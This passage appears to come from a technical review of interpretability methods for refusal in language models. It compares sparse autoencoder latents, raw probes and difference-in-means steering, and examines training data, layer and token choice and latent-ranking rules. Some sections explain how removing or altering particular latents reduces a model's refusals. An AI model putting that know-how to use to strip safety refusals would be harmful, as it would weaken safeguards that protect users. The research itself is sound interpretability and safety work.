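Max-pooling did not help raw probes. The highest value of a violence latent shows whether violence came up anywhere in a conversation, but individual entries of a raw activation have no fixed meaning, so their highest values carry little information. Kantamneni and colleagues tested a fairer raw baseline on 60 of their datasets, an attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token. Max-pooled SAE probes won 19.6% of the time against raw probes on the last token, but only 8.7% of the time once attention probes were added to the comparison. Part of the gain at OpenAI may therefore come from using the whole text.

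Tillman and Mossing also tried adding a question after the text, such as whether it contains violence, and training a raw probe on the activation just before the model would answer. This "prompted probing" needed the fewest labelled examples. It also matched or beat the ordinary raw probe in all four tests on a different kind of data, while the SAE probe did worse than the ordinary raw probe in two of them. However, prompted probing requires an extra run of the model. They recommend it when that extra run is practical, and SAE probes when it isn't but training an SAE is.

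Newer work supports adding the question. *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) trained probes for malicious inputs on three open models and 13 benchmarks, and tested each probe on a benchmark left out of its training. Asking the model to classify the input raised AUC by up to about 0.04, even when the class names were meaningless. Adding something off-topic helped little.

People often consider an SAE when examples are scarce, since a model may over-refuse only a few times in thousands of conversations. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) studied raw and SAE probes trained on between one and ten positive examples for a spam task and an honesty task. They compared training with an equal number of negatives to training with all the negatives available, 1,750 for spam and 340 for honesty. Using all the negatives raised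 the average AUC of the five best probes by 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on honesty.

The extra negatives made almost no difference to AUC when there were 50 or more positives, and the benefit with fewer positives did not clearly carry over from emails to text messages. Having a language model write one synthetic positive for each real one helped about as much as doubling the real examples, though larger amounts could hurt. Adding ordinary replies to the training set is therefore an easy first step for someone with ten over-refusals and thousands of ordinary replies, whichever type of probe they use.

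### Steering

A steering vector has to change the model's behaviour, not just predict it. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for both tasks on 500 concepts at two layers each of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The supervised methods were trained on 144 synthetic examples per concept. For steering, a language model gave each reply three ratings from 0 to 2, for how well it included the concept, followed the instruction and stayed fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of these ratings, so it is zero if any rating is zero.

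| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Raw probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE latent chosen by its published label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen with the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

The 500 concepts came from the SAEs' own published labels, but this may not have favoured SAEs, because many of the labels were poor. When Wu and colleagues picked latents using training examples instead of labels, detection rose from 0.695 to 0.917, only about as good as counting words (0.914). Steering did not improve, so a latent that detects a concept well is not necessarily good for steering.

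The raw probe shows the same split, with near-best detection but the worst steering score in the table. The earlier two-dimensional example suggests why. The best direction for detecting refusal there was (0, 1), which equals 1.25 times the refusal direction, (0.6, 0.8), minus 0.75 times the harm direction, (1, 0). Adding it to an activation would therefore increase refusal and reduce harm. A good detector has to cancel out related features, so steering with it changes those features too.

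Xie (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, compared a single latent with difference-in-means on tasks with clear right answers, and the results varied by task. Difference-in-means got the chat version of Gemma 2 9B to write in JSON 97.6% of the time, compared with 43.9% for the best latent. The latent did better on writing in capitals, with 81.6% success compared with 65.5%. The two methods were about even on replying in a particular language.

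On arithmetic word problems with the base version of the model, the latent raised accuracy on one benchmark from 64.7% to 70.8%, while difference-in-means lowered it to 56.0%. On another, difference-in-means scored higher, at 58.7% to the latent's 52.2%. The latent's effect was close to that of starting the answer with the word "to". Labels were again a poor guide to what a latent did. The latent that produced capitals had a label about rules in user agreements, and one with a label about JSON never produced valid JSON.

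*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) reports a more favorable result for SAEs. Jørgensen and Hansen matched latents to the topic tags that people give their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and kept the 50 best matches from each site. Steering with these latents scored close to LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning that had scored 0.615 in AxBench, but still below prompting. Wu and colleagues had started with a list of concepts and looked for latents to fit them, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen kept only concepts for which the SAE had a well-matched latent. Their result suggests that a good latent can steer well, but it doesn't show whether the SAE has one for refusal.

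### Known and unknown concepts

In 2025, Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind lowered the priority of fundamental SAE research, partly because of their own probing results. They did not think those results were enough by themselves, but other groups had also found that SAEs fell short at probing, steering and removing knowledge from models, and there were few successes against strong baselines. The team reasoned that such successes would be easier to find if SAEs were a big step forward. They also doubted that researchers could fix all the known faults, such as absorption and weak activations that make little sense. They kept SAEs as a tool for exploring puzzling behaviour and expected some uses to remain.

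They were less sure why the SAE probes had performed worse. Perhaps the SAE had failed to learn the right features, or perhaps the model has no single feature for harmful intent and the raw probe succeeded by combining many. The second possibility matters for refusal because raw probes may perform better partly by mixing features, which is the problem an SAE is meant to solve. High accuracy on a test set where harm and refusal occur together therefore cannot show that a probe has isolated refusal.

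In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue that the negative results all come from tasks where the researcher starts with a concept and wants to detect, steer or remove it. The successes come from tasks where the researcher is trying to discover the concept, such as finding out what makes readers click on a headline. For that task, researchers trained an SAE on representations of the headlines, selected latents that predicted clicks, and had a language model describe those latents. This produced more statistically significant hypotheses than methods without an SAE.

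An unreliable latent does less damage in this kind of work. A latent for surprise that misses half of the surprising headlines would make a poor detector, but it can still suggest that surprise matters, and researchers can then test the idea by labelling the headlines directly. Peng and colleagues accept that some readers will care mainly about known concepts, and they do not rule out SAEs there. Nanda makes the same distinction in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, based on the DeepMind team's experience. SAEs were "pretty great" for coming up with unexpected hypotheses, but did worse than simple methods once the team knew which concept it wanted.

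### Choosing a tool for refusal

A raw probe is the better starting point when researchers can label the target in advance, such as whether the model will refuse a given prompt. The labels should record what the model did, and the training set should include harmful prompts that it answered and harmless ones that it refused. Choosing SAE latents by their difference in averages requires the same data, because it would otherwise select harm latents along with refusal latents. An SAE probe becomes worthwhile when someone has to see why a monitor raised an alarm. Yeo and colleagues have used refusal latents as classifier inputs.

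An SAE suits questions whose answer is a feature nobody has named yet, such as why the model refuses a particular harmless prompt, what distinguishes the harmful prompts it answers from those it refuses, or what the difference-in-means vector contains besides refusal. Researchers can look for possible answers among the latents, then check them with new prompts that vary only the suspected feature. For steering, the evidence favours trying both difference-in-means and a latent chosen with labelled examples, and checking each for side effects on unrelated tasks.

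Once an SAE exists, running both tools on the same prompts takes little extra work, and comparing the results is informative. Suppose a raw probe predicts refusal well but a probe on 20 latents does not. Training a second raw probe on the SAE's reconstruction helps locate the problem. If this probe predicts refusal well, the information survived but is spread over many latents or sits in latents outside the 20 selected. If it predicts refusal poorly, the SAE lost the information, so searching its latents won't recover it.

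If both probes do well, it is worth inspecting the latents with the largest weights before trusting either probe. A latent for question marks or prompt length would point to a shortcut in the data, which the raw probe has probably learned too. It is also worth reading the prompts on which the two probes disagree. Some will be wrongly labelled, like the faulty grammar examples, and others may be harmful prompts that the model answers or harmless ones that it refuses.

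## Choosing the autoencoder, its training data, the layer and the token

Whether an SAE preserves information about refusal depends heavily on its training text. Most published SAEs were trained on web pages and similar documents, which contain few requests to an assistant and even fewer refusals. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues studied this problem in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* (2024), after finding that a Gemma Scope SAE spread the refusal direction in Gemma 2 2B over many latents.

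### One model, two training sets

They trained two SAEs on the middle layer of Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat, a small model with 24 layers. They trained one on the Pile, a large collection of web text and other documents, and the other on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a set of logged conversations with various chat models. Both SAEs used the standard ReLU design, with 32,768 latents and 400 million training tokens. They wrapped each Pile passage in the model's chat format, as if a user had sent it, so that the training data for both SAEs would include the formatting tokens.

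| Training text | Test text | L0 | Explained variance | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat logs | Chat logs | 57 | 81% | 0.39 |
| Web text | Chat logs | 75 | 75% | 0.50 |
| Chat logs | Web text | 71 | 74% | 0.62 |
| Web text | Web text | 63 | 81% | 0.28 |

On chat logs, the web SAE explained six points less of the variance despite using more latents. This gap is modest, and the web SAE might seem good enough from these figures alone.

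The gap was much larger for refusal. The team took 64 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions and computed the difference-in-means vector at the last token. They then passed the same activations through each SAE and recomputed the vector from the reconstructions. The chat SAE's vector was clearly closer to the original in both direction and length than the web SAE's. Even an SAE trained only on the users' messages, about 100 million tokens, did better than the web SAE.

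They also measured how many latents it takes to represent the vector. The decoder's constant cancels in the subtraction, so the rebuilt vector is

r̂ = Σ (average zᵢ on harmful prompts − average zᵢ on harmless prompts) dᵢ

The team ranked the latents by the size of the difference in brackets, kept the top k, and refitted their weights to match the original vector as closely as possible. It took more than 32 latents from the web SAE to beat a single latent from the chat SAE.

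The chat SAE's two highest-ranked latents fired on the formatting tokens at the end of harmful requests. In the web SAE, the top latent often fired at the end of an assistant's reply, and the next one fired on line breaks, often in text about chemistry. The web latent best aligned with the refusal direction fired on harmful words such as "bomb". Removing the direction of the best-aligned chat latent reduced refusal more than removing that of the best-aligned web latent.

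These results do not show that the chat SAE separated refusal from harm. The target was the difference-in-means vector, which mixes the two, so an SAE with a single latent for "harmful request that I will refuse" would easily pass the test. Kissane and colleagues describe their best latent as "refusal" or "end of harmful request". Training on chat logs could even produce a merged latent if the model tends to refuse most of the harmful requests in them.

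### Why rare concepts drop out

A latent lowers the training loss only on tokens where its feature is present. If a feature of strength s occurs on a fraction p of tokens, a latent that reconstructs it perfectly reduces the average squared error by about p × s². Suppose one request in 20 in a chat log is harmful and each turn has 250 tokens. The end of a harmful request occurs once in 5,000 tokens. If it occurs once in 5 million tokens of web text, a latent for it reduces the error only a thousandth as much there. Training on web text will fill a dictionary of 32,768 latents with more common features, such as line breaks in chemistry texts.

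Harmful subject matter is much more common on the web than harmful instructions, which may be why the web SAE had a latent for harm but no clean one for refusal. Kissane and colleagues cite earlier work at Anthropic that found that a concept's frequency in the training text largely determines whether the dictionary includes it, and that rarer concepts require larger dictionaries. One can therefore enlarge the dictionary or choose text in which the concept is more common. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) takes the second approach and trains a 12,288-latent SAE for Llama 3.2 3B Instruct on a balanced set of safety prompts. Such a specialised SAE may represent ordinary text poorly, which would make it harder to notice when a supposed refusal latent responds to something unrelated.

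### Training text and model version

Kissane and colleagues also trained an SAE on each dataset using the base version of the model, and tested both on the chat model's refusal direction. The base-model SAE trained on chat logs reconstructed this direction better than the chat-model SAE trained on web text, and it had a latent closer to the direction. The training text therefore mattered more than the model version for this task.

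The study covered one model with half a billion parameters and one SAE design. It trained only one SAE per dataset, so chance differences between training runs could also explain part of the gap. Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, later provided a partial check on a larger model, Gemma 2 2B, with a different SAE design, JumpReLU. They took Gemma Scope SAEs for five middle layers and continued training them on LMSYS-Chat-1M. The adapted SAE reconstructed the refusal direction with a cosine similarity of 0.98, compared with 0.86 for the original. On the model's replies to harmless instructions, the increase in loss fell from 0.13–0.18 to 0.02–0.04. The adaptation changed both the text and the model version, so the comparison doesn't show which mattered more.

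Base-model SAEs often work on chat models because a chat model is a base model with further training, which tends to leave the residual stream similar. *SAEs (usually) transfer between base and chat models*, an earlier study by the team that ran the Qwen experiment, tested this on several models. In the middle layers of Mistral 7B and Qwen1.5 0.5B, base-model SAEs did about as well on the chat versions as SAEs trained on those versions. They failed on the original Gemma 2B, whose weights had changed unusually much in chat training. *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?* likewise concludes that transfer depends on the model and the fine-tuning.

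Transfer may also depend on depth. *DLM-Scope* (2026) tested it in Dream-7B, a diffusion model that generates text by filling in masked tokens. Base-model SAEs worked almost as well as those trained on the instruction-tuned version, except at the deepest layer. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) relied on transfer in a much larger model. It took an SAE with 2.1 million latents, trained on a middle layer of the GPT-4o base model, and applied it to conversations with later versions.

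These comparisons mostly average over all tokens, so they could miss a failure on the few that matter for refusal. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) notes that earlier work found concepts with no direction in the base model, but traces some of these findings to artefacts of the sparsity penalty. If chat training creates a new refusal feature, no base-model SAE can have learned it. The success of the base-model SAE trained on chat logs suggests that at least part of the refusal direction in Qwen1.5 0.5B, possibly a representation of harm, existed before chat training.

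### What the open suites cover

In their paper on Qwen3, He and colleagues compare the main open SAE suites. The table below combines their comparison with details from the suites' own papers, and counts only residual-stream SAEs.

| Suite | Models | Layers | Latents per SAE | Model version and training text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2: 2B, 9B, 27B | All; some for 27B | 16,000 to 1 million | Base, some chat for 9B; pretraining text |
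| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3: 270M to 27B | All | 16,000 to 1 million | Base, on pretraining text; chat, on conversations |
| Llama Scope | Llama 3.1 8B | All | 32,000 or 128,000 | Base; mostly web text |
| *Qwen-Scope* | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models | All | 32,000 to 128,000 | Base, except chat for Qwen3.5-27B; pretraining text |
| He and colleagues | Qwen3: 1.7B, 4B, 8B | All; first nine for 8B | 16,000 or 65,000 | Chat; educational web text |

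In theory, Gemma Scope 2 is the best fit for refusal. McDougall and colleagues took the prompts for its chat SAEs from LMSYS-Chat-1M and another open collection. The Gemma models wrote the replies, so the training text presumably includes some of each model's own refusals. He and colleagues argue that their SAEs are closer to real use than those of *Qwen-Scope* because they come from chat models. But they trained them on web text, and this combination of chat model and web text did worse in the Qwen1.5 experiment. They still found a latent whose direction increases refusal when added, so the search can succeed even with SAEs trained on web text.

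### Width and L0

A wider dictionary has room for rarer concepts and usually reconstructs activations better. For layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports 76% explained variance with about 16,000 latents and 79% with four times as many, at an L0 of about 40. McDougall and colleagues found that greater width and higher L0 improved reconstruction without significantly affecting automated interpretability scores. They also warn that there is no agreed measure of SAE quality.

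A wider SAE can also split a general refusal latent into separate ones for medical, legal and violent requests, or stop it from firing on some requests through absorption. He et al. suspect both problems in their wider SAEs for attention outputs, which preserved the model's predictions less reliably than narrower ones at the same L0.

A very low L0 encourages an SAE to merge features. If it can use only ten latents on a token, representing harm and refusal with one latent frees another for something else. Starting with an L0 between 50 and 100 and comparing two widths on the same prompts is sensible. If only the wider SAE has a refusal latent, the concept was probably too rare for the narrower one. If the wider SAE has a dozen topic-specific latents where the narrower one has a single general latent, it has probably split the feature.

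### Which layer

Each of these SAEs reads one layer, so researchers have to choose which layer to search for refusal. He and colleagues used the layer where the selection method of Arditi and colleagues found the best refusal vector, ignoring the last fifth of the layers. In Qwen3-1.7B, this was layer 18 of 28. Yeo and colleagues used a similar search and chose layer 15 of 26 in Gemma 2 2B and layer 11 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B. The best layer is therefore usually somewhere in the middle, but its relative depth varies between models.

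SAE quality also varies with depth. In Qwen3-1.7B, He and colleagues found that reconstructions of the residual stream preserved the model's predictions well in the first two layers, much less well in the next few, and gradually better after that. The layer where a mixed vector has the strongest effect is also not necessarily the layer where an SAE best separates the vector's parts. Since most suites cover every layer, trying a few neighbouring layers takes little extra work. In Gemma Scope 2, though, the million-latent SAEs exist only at about 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of each model's depth.

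### Which token

An SAE produces a separate set of latent values for every token, and a latent that fires on "bomb" may be inactive by the end of the prompt. Most refusal studies use activations from the formatting tokens just before the reply, as Arditi and colleagues did. Yeo and colleagues tested this choice in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. Their refusal latents were most active on these tokens, and activity dropped sharply when the team left the tokens out. Yeo and colleagues suggest that harmful words earlier in the prompt trigger the latents, and that the latents peak at the end because safety training used the same chat format.

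Latents for harmful words tend to fire on the words themselves, so reading latents at the end of the prompt also avoids some of the confusion between harm and refusal. Many base-model SAEs handle the formatting tokens poorly because their training text rarely or never included them.

He and colleagues selected latents from the reply instead. They ran the model on a harmful request followed by a refusal and kept latents that were active on at least five tokens of the refusal. This is a reasonable way to find latents for the language of refusal, but some of them may fire only after the apology has begun, which is too late for a monitor meant to detect refusal as it forms.

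### A few very large activations

Early layers write huge values, called massive activations, into a few entries of the residual stream on a few tokens, often the first one in the text. Other tokens then attend heavily to these few tokens, regardless of what the few tokens contain. Massive activations put between 70% and 99.9% of the variance along a single direction in the middle layers of the ten models studied in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*.

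This inflates explained variance. If a share w of the variance lies along the dominant direction and the SAE rebuilds that part almost perfectly, then

unexplained share of the remaining variance ≈ total unexplained share / (1 − w)

When w = 97% and the SAE explains 99% of the total variance, it still leaves a third of the other 3% unexplained, and refusal would normally be in that 3%. In Qwen2.5-7B, SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance not counted in w.

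Massive activations also distort the latents. Squared error gives large activations disproportionate weight, and on tokens with massive activations, the SAEs for three of the models used about 63 of their 64 active latents to rebuild the dominant direction. Each training run did this with a different set of latents, whose components in other directions cancelled out. Removing one of these latents upsets the cancellation and damages the model's predictions, so the latent looks important. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 latents whose removal did the most damage had no match in another run. Someone searching for refusal by removing latents one at a time could easily select these.

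Researchers who train their own SAE can subtract the dominant direction first and add it back after reconstruction. This reduced the error in the remaining variance by 1% to 34%, depending on the model. With a downloaded SAE, researchers can instead exclude latents whose decoder directions have a squared cosine similarity of 0.01 or more with the dominant direction, which removes 1% to 4% of the latents that ever fire.

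This affects some open suites more than others. For most Gemma Scope and Llama Scope SAEs, the unexplained share is almost the same with and without the dominant direction. For the Gemma Scope 2 SAEs tested, all from the 1-billion-parameter model, leaving that direction out typically doubles the unexplained share. *Qwen-Scope* removed extremely large activations from the training data, so users have to remove them too. At layer 7 of Qwen3-8B, the suite's SAE with 50 active latents did worse than predicting the average activation when the test included every token. When the test excluded the 0.8% of tokens with the largest activations, the SAE explained 76% of the variance.

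Skipping the first token reduced the dominant direction's share from 97% to 3% in Llama 3.1 8B, but in Qwen2.5-7B the share stayed above 99%. Even after skipping the first token, it is therefore worth checking how large the activations on the formatting tokens are before looking for refusal in them.

### Averaging over a whole turn

Reading one token can miss properties that develop over a long reply, while reading every token produces too many latent values to inspect. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (Der, Kamath and Thompson, 2026) averages the residual stream over all the tokens in one turn of a conversation and trains an SAE on these averages. With 128 active latents per input, an ordinary SAE produces about 45,000 active latent values for a 351-token reply, while a turn-averaged SAE produces 128. Averaging also weakens features tied to particular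 words, since these vary from token to token, and preserves features that persist throughout the turn.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) compares turn-averaged and ordinary SAEs on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In one example, the assistant wrongly answered that 95 is the highest number below 100 without the digit 9. The turn-averaged SAE had active latents for incorrect answers to number puzzles, while the ordinary SAE's latents concerned digits and arithmetic. A language model judge preferred the turn-averaged latents 77% of the time as a complete description of a turn. They were less useful for picking out the right turn from a set of ten, with 74% accuracy compared with 95% for ordinary latents, which often identify specific words.

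Turn-averaged SAEs reconstruct averages more accurately than single tokens, and ordinary SAEs do the reverse. Der and colleagues divided the squared reconstruction error by the squared length of the input, so an output of all zeros would score 1. The turn-averaged SAE scored 0.10 on averages but 1.80 on single tokens, and the ordinary SAE scored 0.16 on single tokens but 0.36 on averages. A combined design, which trains half of the latents to rebuild averages as well, scored 0.12 on averages and 0.17 on single tokens.

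For refusal, a turn-averaged SAE seems better suited to reviewing finished conversations, for example to find replies that appear to comply but avoid the question. It would probably be poor at detecting refusal before the reply. If refusal has strength 1 on only the last five tokens of a 200-token user turn, its average strength over the turn is 0.025.

### Checking a downloaded SAE

Many failures come from simple mismatches. The SAE has to match the exact model and the exact place in the layer. Kissane and colleagues read the input to layer 13, which is the output of layer 12. Some SAEs expect rescaled activations, whereas McDougall and colleagues built the scaling into the weights. A quick test is to run the SAE on ordinary text and compare its L0 with the published value. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Gemma Scope SAEs with labelled L0s of 36 and 70 had measured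 L0s of 38 and 76. A value several times the label would suggest the wrong layer or missing preprocessing.

The next step is to measure L0 and explained variance on prompts in the model's own chat format, at the tokens chosen for reading refusal. The explained variance calculation should exclude the dominant direction. If the SAE does much worse on these tokens than on ordinary text, its latents may not describe them well.

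The reconstruction test then shows whether the SAE preserves the refusal direction, with the cosine similarities of 0.86 and 0.98 from Gemma 2 2B as rough reference points. It helps to repeat the test with a vector made by subtracting the activations for harmful prompts the model answered from those for harmful prompts it refused. In the earlier two-dimensional example, this gives (2.6, 0.8) − (2, 0) = (0.6, 0.8), which is the refusal direction alone. If an SAE reconstructs the usual vector but not this one, it has probably captured harm but not refusal. Real prompts will separate the two less cleanly, because the requests a model refuses are often also the more serious ones.

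It also helps to run the model on the reconstructions and check whether it still refuses and answers the same prompts, because the loss alone can mislead. When Yeo and colleagues inserted an original Gemma Scope SAE at layer 15, the loss on harmful prompts fell from 5.65 to 5.37. The model predicted the text of these prompts better, but that is still a change in the model and could come with a change in refusal.

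If an SAE fails these tests, it may help to use a chat version or a wider dictionary, or to continue training the SAE on conversations. Training a new one need not take much compute. *FaithfulSAE* (2025) used a single consumer graphics card and 100 to 150 million tokens per SAE, including text generated by the models themselves.

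## Picking out the latents tied to refusal

Even an SAE that preserves the refusal direction has tens of thousands of latents, and perhaps only a handful of them matter for refusal. Labels are an unreliable guide to what a latent does, so researchers rank latents with a formula instead of relying on a quick search of the labels for words like "refuse". Four formulas are common, and each tends to favour a different kind of wrong latent.

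### Four ranking rules

The rules start from two sets of prompts, usually harmful ones that the model refused and harmless ones that it answered. The simplest rule compares the average value of latent i in the two sets:

mean difference = mean(zᵢ on refused prompts) − mean(zᵢ on answered prompts)

Difference-in-means, applied to latents, ranks them by how much their mean values differ between the two sets. Because some latents take much larger values than others, one with large, erratic values can outrank one with small, consistent values. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) correct for this with Cohen's d, which divides the mean difference by the typical spread within the sets. A latent with a difference of 9 and a spread of 15 scores 0.6, so it ranks below one with a difference of 4.5 and a spread of 3, which scores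 1.5.

Another rule, which Joad and colleagues use, counts only whether a latent fires:

firing-rate difference = share of refused prompts with zᵢ > 0 − share of answered prompts with zᵢ > 0

Large activations no longer dominate the score, but a barely active latent counts as much as a strongly active one. A latent with an activation of 1 on every harmless prompt and 10 on every harmful one therefore scores zero.

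The cosine rule ignores latent values and compares the latent's decoder direction dᵢ with the difference-in-means vector r:

cosine = (dᵢ · r) / (‖dᵢ‖ ‖r‖)

Since r mixes refusal with harm, this rule can rank a harm latent highly. It can also select a latent that never fires on the prompts in question.

Attribution estimates a latent's effect on the first word of the reply. Let m be the probability of "I", as in "I'm sorry", minus the probability of "Here", as in "Here are some ideas". If the latent has the value zᵢ on a refused prompt and zᵢ′ on a similar prompt that the model answers, then

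attribution = (zᵢ − zᵢ′) × ∂m/∂zᵢ

The derivative is the change in m per unit change in the latent. A single backward pass through the model gives the derivative for every latent, whereas changing latents one at a time would take a separate run for each. The rule is weak because "I" also begins many replies that are not refusals. The estimate can also fail when the model is almost certain to say "I". A small change in the latent then has almost no effect on m, so the derivative is near zero even if a large change would alter the reply. Integrated gradients, a common refinement, averages the derivative over several points between the two sets of values.

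The table shows how the rules might score five invented latents.

| Latent | Mean difference | Firing-rate difference | Cosine | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent subject matter | 9.0 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| Request for instructions | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Product safety warnings | 0.2 | 0.03 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| Reply beginning with "I" | 2.5 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Declining a request | 4.5 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.20 |

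Each rule ranks a different latent first and the latent for declining a request second. Combining rules can help. If we keep the three latents with the highest cosine and rank those by attribution, the latent for declining comes first.

Comparing harmful prompts the model refused with harmful prompts it answered should also help, because the latent for violent subject matter would then rank lower in the first two rankings.

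### What the differences pick up

Ma and colleagues tested how often difference-based rules select latents that respond to superficial cues. For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they took the 100 latents with the highest Cohen's d between step-by-step reasoning and ordinary text. They then inserted a few of each latent's most activating words into ordinary text. Depending on the combination, this activated 45% to 90% of the selected latents.

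Their mathematical analysis suggests one reason: an SAE can represent a fixed cue, such as the word "wait", with one latent, but reasoning varies between passages and would need many small latent values, which the sparsity penalty suppresses. Refusals have similar cues in their stock openings. Reading latents before the reply begins avoids these, but the harmful words in the prompt remain as cues.

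A latent can also score high without the model relying on it. Ferrando and colleagues used firing rates to select their latent for unrecognised names, and adding this latent makes Gemma 2 2B decline to answer. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, found that this steering pushes the latent far beyond its usual range. When they set it to values it reaches on real unknown names, the model declined barely more often.

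Conversely, a latent with a modest score can matter. In Kazei's study of questions that Qwen3-1.7B could not answer, one latent was active on all 147 refusals but also on 49% of the wrong answers, so its firing-rate difference was only 0.51. Its decoder direction promotes "As", the usual first word of these refusals, and steering confirmed that the latent affects this opening. Kazei tested only this latent causally, so the evidence for the others is correlational.

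*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (Liu, Wang and Zou, 2026) compared ranking rules by how well the selected latents steered a model. It also tested mutual information, which measures how much a latent's value reveals about the model's behaviour. On a sentiment task with Llama 2 7B, the success rate was 66% for mutual information, 60% for mean difference and 47% for firing-rate difference. The order reversed on Gemma 2 2B, where the same rules scored 44%, 47% and 48%.

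Liu and colleagues also replaced the lower half of a top-100 list with random picks from ranks 50 to 150, and found that some of the 32 resulting sets steered better than the original list. They attribute this partly to feature splitting, in which several latents share a concept, because some of those latents score poorly but steer well. Adding latents with decoder directions close to those of the top-ranked ones improved success in all 24 comparisons, by up to 4.5 percentage points. None of their tasks involved refusal, but a refusal latent split by topic would cause the same problem, since the latents for rarer topics would rank low.

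### A shortlist by cosine, then attribution

Yeo and colleagues combined two of the rules to find refusal latents in the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, using the Gemma Scope and Llama Scope SAEs. In every layer, they shortlisted the latents whose decoder directions had the highest cosine similarity with the refusal direction. They then used integrated gradients to rank the shortlist by attribution to the first word of the reply, and kept the top few. They compared this method with cosine similarity alone, attribution alone and mean difference, and judged each by how much refusal changed on three sets of harmful prompts when they altered the selected latents.

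The combined method found small sets of latents that influenced refusal in both models. Attribution alone mostly did badly, and its top latents in Gemma often concerned creativity or programming syntax. Yeo and colleagues explain that refusal spans many words, so a score based on one word measures it poorly. The shortlist helps by removing latents that affect the first word for unrelated reasons.

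Cosine alone worked on Llama but failed on Gemma, probably because it favoured latents near the layer where the team had measured the refusal direction. The comparison didn't isolate the effect of cosine, though, because the cosine-only method ranked the latents of all layers together, while the combined method took some from each layer. Ranking by cosine within each layer might have done better.

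Mean difference often selected latents that had little to do with refusal. Changing the latents it selected in Gemma reduced accuracy on maths word problems from 62.2% to 23.2%, while changing those selected by the combined method reduced it to 60.1%.

Yeo and colleagues selected latents separately for each prompt and tested them on the same prompts. The comparison therefore shows which method best explains a given refusal but doesn't establish that the latents generalise. The shortlist also depends on r, so a latent that matters for refusal but points in a different direction never reaches the attribution step.

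Massive activations can also distort attribution, which likewise ranks latents by the effect of changing them. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, an average of 87% of the 50 most important latents for Gemma 2 2B had a match in an SAE from another training run, compared with 56% for Llama 3.1 8B and only 6% for Qwen2.5-7B. Someone using Yeo and colleagues' method on Qwen2.5 should therefore check that the selected latents recur in a second SAE.

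In *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025) searched the same two models for latents whose removal affects refusal. In Llama, 77 of the 110 latents they found were inactive on the prompts used, as were 1,656 of 2,538 in Gemma. The team infers that these inactive latents are backups that switch on when others are suppressed. Selecting latents by activity will miss them. Most of the selected latents had labels about punctuation or programming, so either the labels or the selection may have been poor.

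### Separate latents for harm and refusal

Yeo and colleagues tested whether harm and refusal have separate latents. They chose seven categories of harmful request that the models usually refused, such as fraud and physical harm, and selected a set of latents for each. Seven latents in Gemma and ten in Llama appeared in all seven sets. They called these refusal latents and treated the rest as harm latents. Several of the refusal latents had example passages about caution or needing permission.

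Changing the shared latents affected refusal more than changing the category-specific ones, even those from the same category as the request. In Llama, changing only the category-specific latents had little effect.

The team then tested whether harm latents influence refusal latents. They intervened on the harm latents and measured how much the refusal latents' activity fell on the formatting tokens at the end of the prompt. As a control, they intervened on random sets with 100 times as many latents.

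| Model | Fall in refusal latents: harm latents changed | Fall in refusal latents: random latents changed | Fall in probability of "I": harm latents changed | Fall in probability of "I": random latents changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.71 | 0.06 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.51 | 0.19 | 0.37 | 0.04 |

This supports a sequence in which harm latents respond to the content of a request and then activate the refusal latents, but there is another possible explanation. All the harm latents came from the shortlist, so their decoder directions partly align with the refusal direction, with an average cosine of 0.19 compared with 0.23 for the refusal latents. Changing them therefore also changes the activation along the refusal direction, which could suppress refusal latents without any step from harm to refusal. The random latents used as a control mostly lack this alignment, so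 a better control would use latents unrelated to harm whose decoder directions have the same cosine with the refusal direction.

The division into harm and refusal latents depends on how they are defined. A latent for danger in general would count as a refusal latent because it would appear in all seven sets. Yeo and colleagues found that some latents outside the shared set, for concepts such as violence, legal terms and consequences, also appeared in several categories. They suggest there may be intermediate steps between harm and refusal, such as legality.

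Evidence that does not depend on an SAE also suggests that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* compared activations at the last token of the user's request and the last token of the whole prompt, after the formatting. At the end of the request, harmful prompts that the model answered resembled other harmful prompts. At the end of the whole prompt, they resembled harmless prompts that the model answered. Harmless prompts that the model refused showed the reverse pattern.

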